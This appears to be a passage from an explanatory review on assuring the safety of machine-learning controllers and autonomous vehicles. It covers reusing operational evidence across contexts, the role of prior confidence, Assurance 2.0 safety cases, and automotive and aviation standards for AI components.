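After a change of context, assessors commonly either reuse old evidence in full or discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) looks for a way to give it partial weight. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter, when 14% of situations are adverse, goes on to drive there in summer, when 9% are. The assessor is 80% confident for each season that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim to be supported is that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. After 200 successful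 summer scenarios, confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 successful winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Those winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds very little.

This exchange rate of about eight to one depends on the chosen numbers, and the example uses no real driving data. The example also covers the easier case, a move to conditions that are probably no worse. The method doesn't help a car tested in summer that has to drive in winter, because nobody can be 90% confident that winter is no worse. The vehicle itself also stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A fault that changes the machine raises the same difficulty as winter, because a drone with a damaged motor is almost always less safe than the healthy drone that built up the record.

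### Where the initial confidence comes from

All these results depend on how confident someone was before the tests, and researchers disagree about where that confidence should come from. Akella and colleagues, who added the measured model error to their simulator, expected the hardware to behave as the simulator did. In the two-case calculation, comparing the model with the machine lowers q, which running more simulations cannot do. But the comparison lowers q only for errors that appear under the conditions in which it was made.

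Machine learning rules out most of the established ways of showing that a design is correct, so more reliance on operational testing, and on simulation as far as it can be trusted, "seems inevitable" to Zhao and colleagues. According to their tables, a farm vehicle that is allowed one failure in 1,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 miles of failure-free testing if the assessor is 90% confident before testing that it is ten times better than that. For deaths on public roads, the number of miles is in the tens or hundreds of millions.

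Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that airliners are safer than any test could have shown. The rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the whole service life of all aircraft of one type. That is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to the limit of one failure in a billion hours. They attribute the airliners' success to confidence that existed before the tests. If there is 95% confidence that a system has no critical fault, n hours without a failure make another 10n hours without one likely. For a system about which little was known beforehand, Littlewood's result gives an even chance of another n hours.

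The two-case calculation agrees. With q = 5%, the chance of surviving another 10n hours is at least 96%, but almost all of that comes from the initial 95%, and the tests add only about one percentage point. Bloomfield and Rushby's other proposal makes better use of tests. At first, a manufacturer needs assurance only for a few aircraft over a few months, and each period of safe operation then supports a claim about a somewhat longer one. They think that about 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin. But a fault too rare to appear in the early months can still cause failures later, when many more aircraft are flying.

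The initial confidence therefore needs its own justification, and Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building one is called *Assurance 2.0*. A safety case in this style is a tree. The top claim, such as "x stays between −2 and 2", rests on smaller claims that together must imply it with certainty. If they only suggest it, the argument is incomplete, because the gap may hide a flaw. The evidence and the stated assumptions are at the bottom. Each piece of evidence needs two steps, first a claim about what was measured and then a claim about what the measurement means for the system.

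For the example plant, the top claim might split into one smaller claim for each hazard: wind, a weak actuator, a lagging actuator, a faulty sensor. This split requires a *side-claim* that the list contains every hazard. An unforeseen fault is, by definition, a hazard missing from the list, so it makes the side-claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest supporting the side-claim with evidence that the engineers diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis, which is evidence about the people and their procedure rather than the machine.

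Reviewers are expected to challenge the tree, and each objection becomes a *defeater* that the developers have to refute or accept as a *residual doubt*. For example, "The actuator may lag behind its commands" is a defeater for the proof with k = 20. The developers could answer it with measurements from a test bench, or by lowering the gain. They can stop when they have considered every credible objection thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that would change the decision. Some doubt may remain, but they have to write it down.

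Bloomfield and Rushby wrote mainly about conventional systems and treat machine learning elsewhere. Their standard requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, which nobody has for a neural network with thousands of weights. Like Zhao and colleagues, they therefore base the strongest argument on the parts that engineers do understand, such as the monitor and the backup. This approach helps only if those parts do not share the network's model errors.

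### What the rules ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Manufacturers must rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well a driver could control it, and apply more rigour to hazards with higher ratings. The standard also requires evidence about individual software components and tests of the embedded software, according to Salako and Muhammad's 2026 survey of the standards.

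ISO 21448 covers the harder case in which every part works as designed but the vehicle is still dangerous, for example because its software misreads an unusual scene. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known to engineers and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to shrink the two hazardous groups. The unknown hazardous scenarios correspond to a controller's unknown unknowns. Since nobody can list them, the standard calls for work to continue after vehicles enter service, in addition to measures in design and testing. The related ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to AI components, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine a safety case for an autonomous product. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, UL 4600 also explicitly encourages the use of operational evidence.

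A manufacturer could not satisfy these standards with theory and simulation alone, because the standards require tests of the actual software and attention to what happens in service. They do not specify a number of failure-free miles, so the manufacturer has to argue that its evidence is enough.

European and American regulations for large aeroplanes accept calculations in place of flight tests of flying qualities only if the calculations are based on test results and are equally accurate. A simulator can therefore replace some flight tests once others have confirmed its accuracy.

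Learned controllers fit awkwardly into this system. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning, under which developers should define the conditions of use, manage the training data and verify the trained model. It covers networks that stop learning before approval, but not yet reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the controllers described here, or controllers that keep learning in service. EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into formal rules. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write technical standards for aviation, have been working on a joint process standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A process standard lists the steps for developers to carry out and document, so compliance would add to the confidence that exists before the tests, as a diligent hazard analysis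 does.
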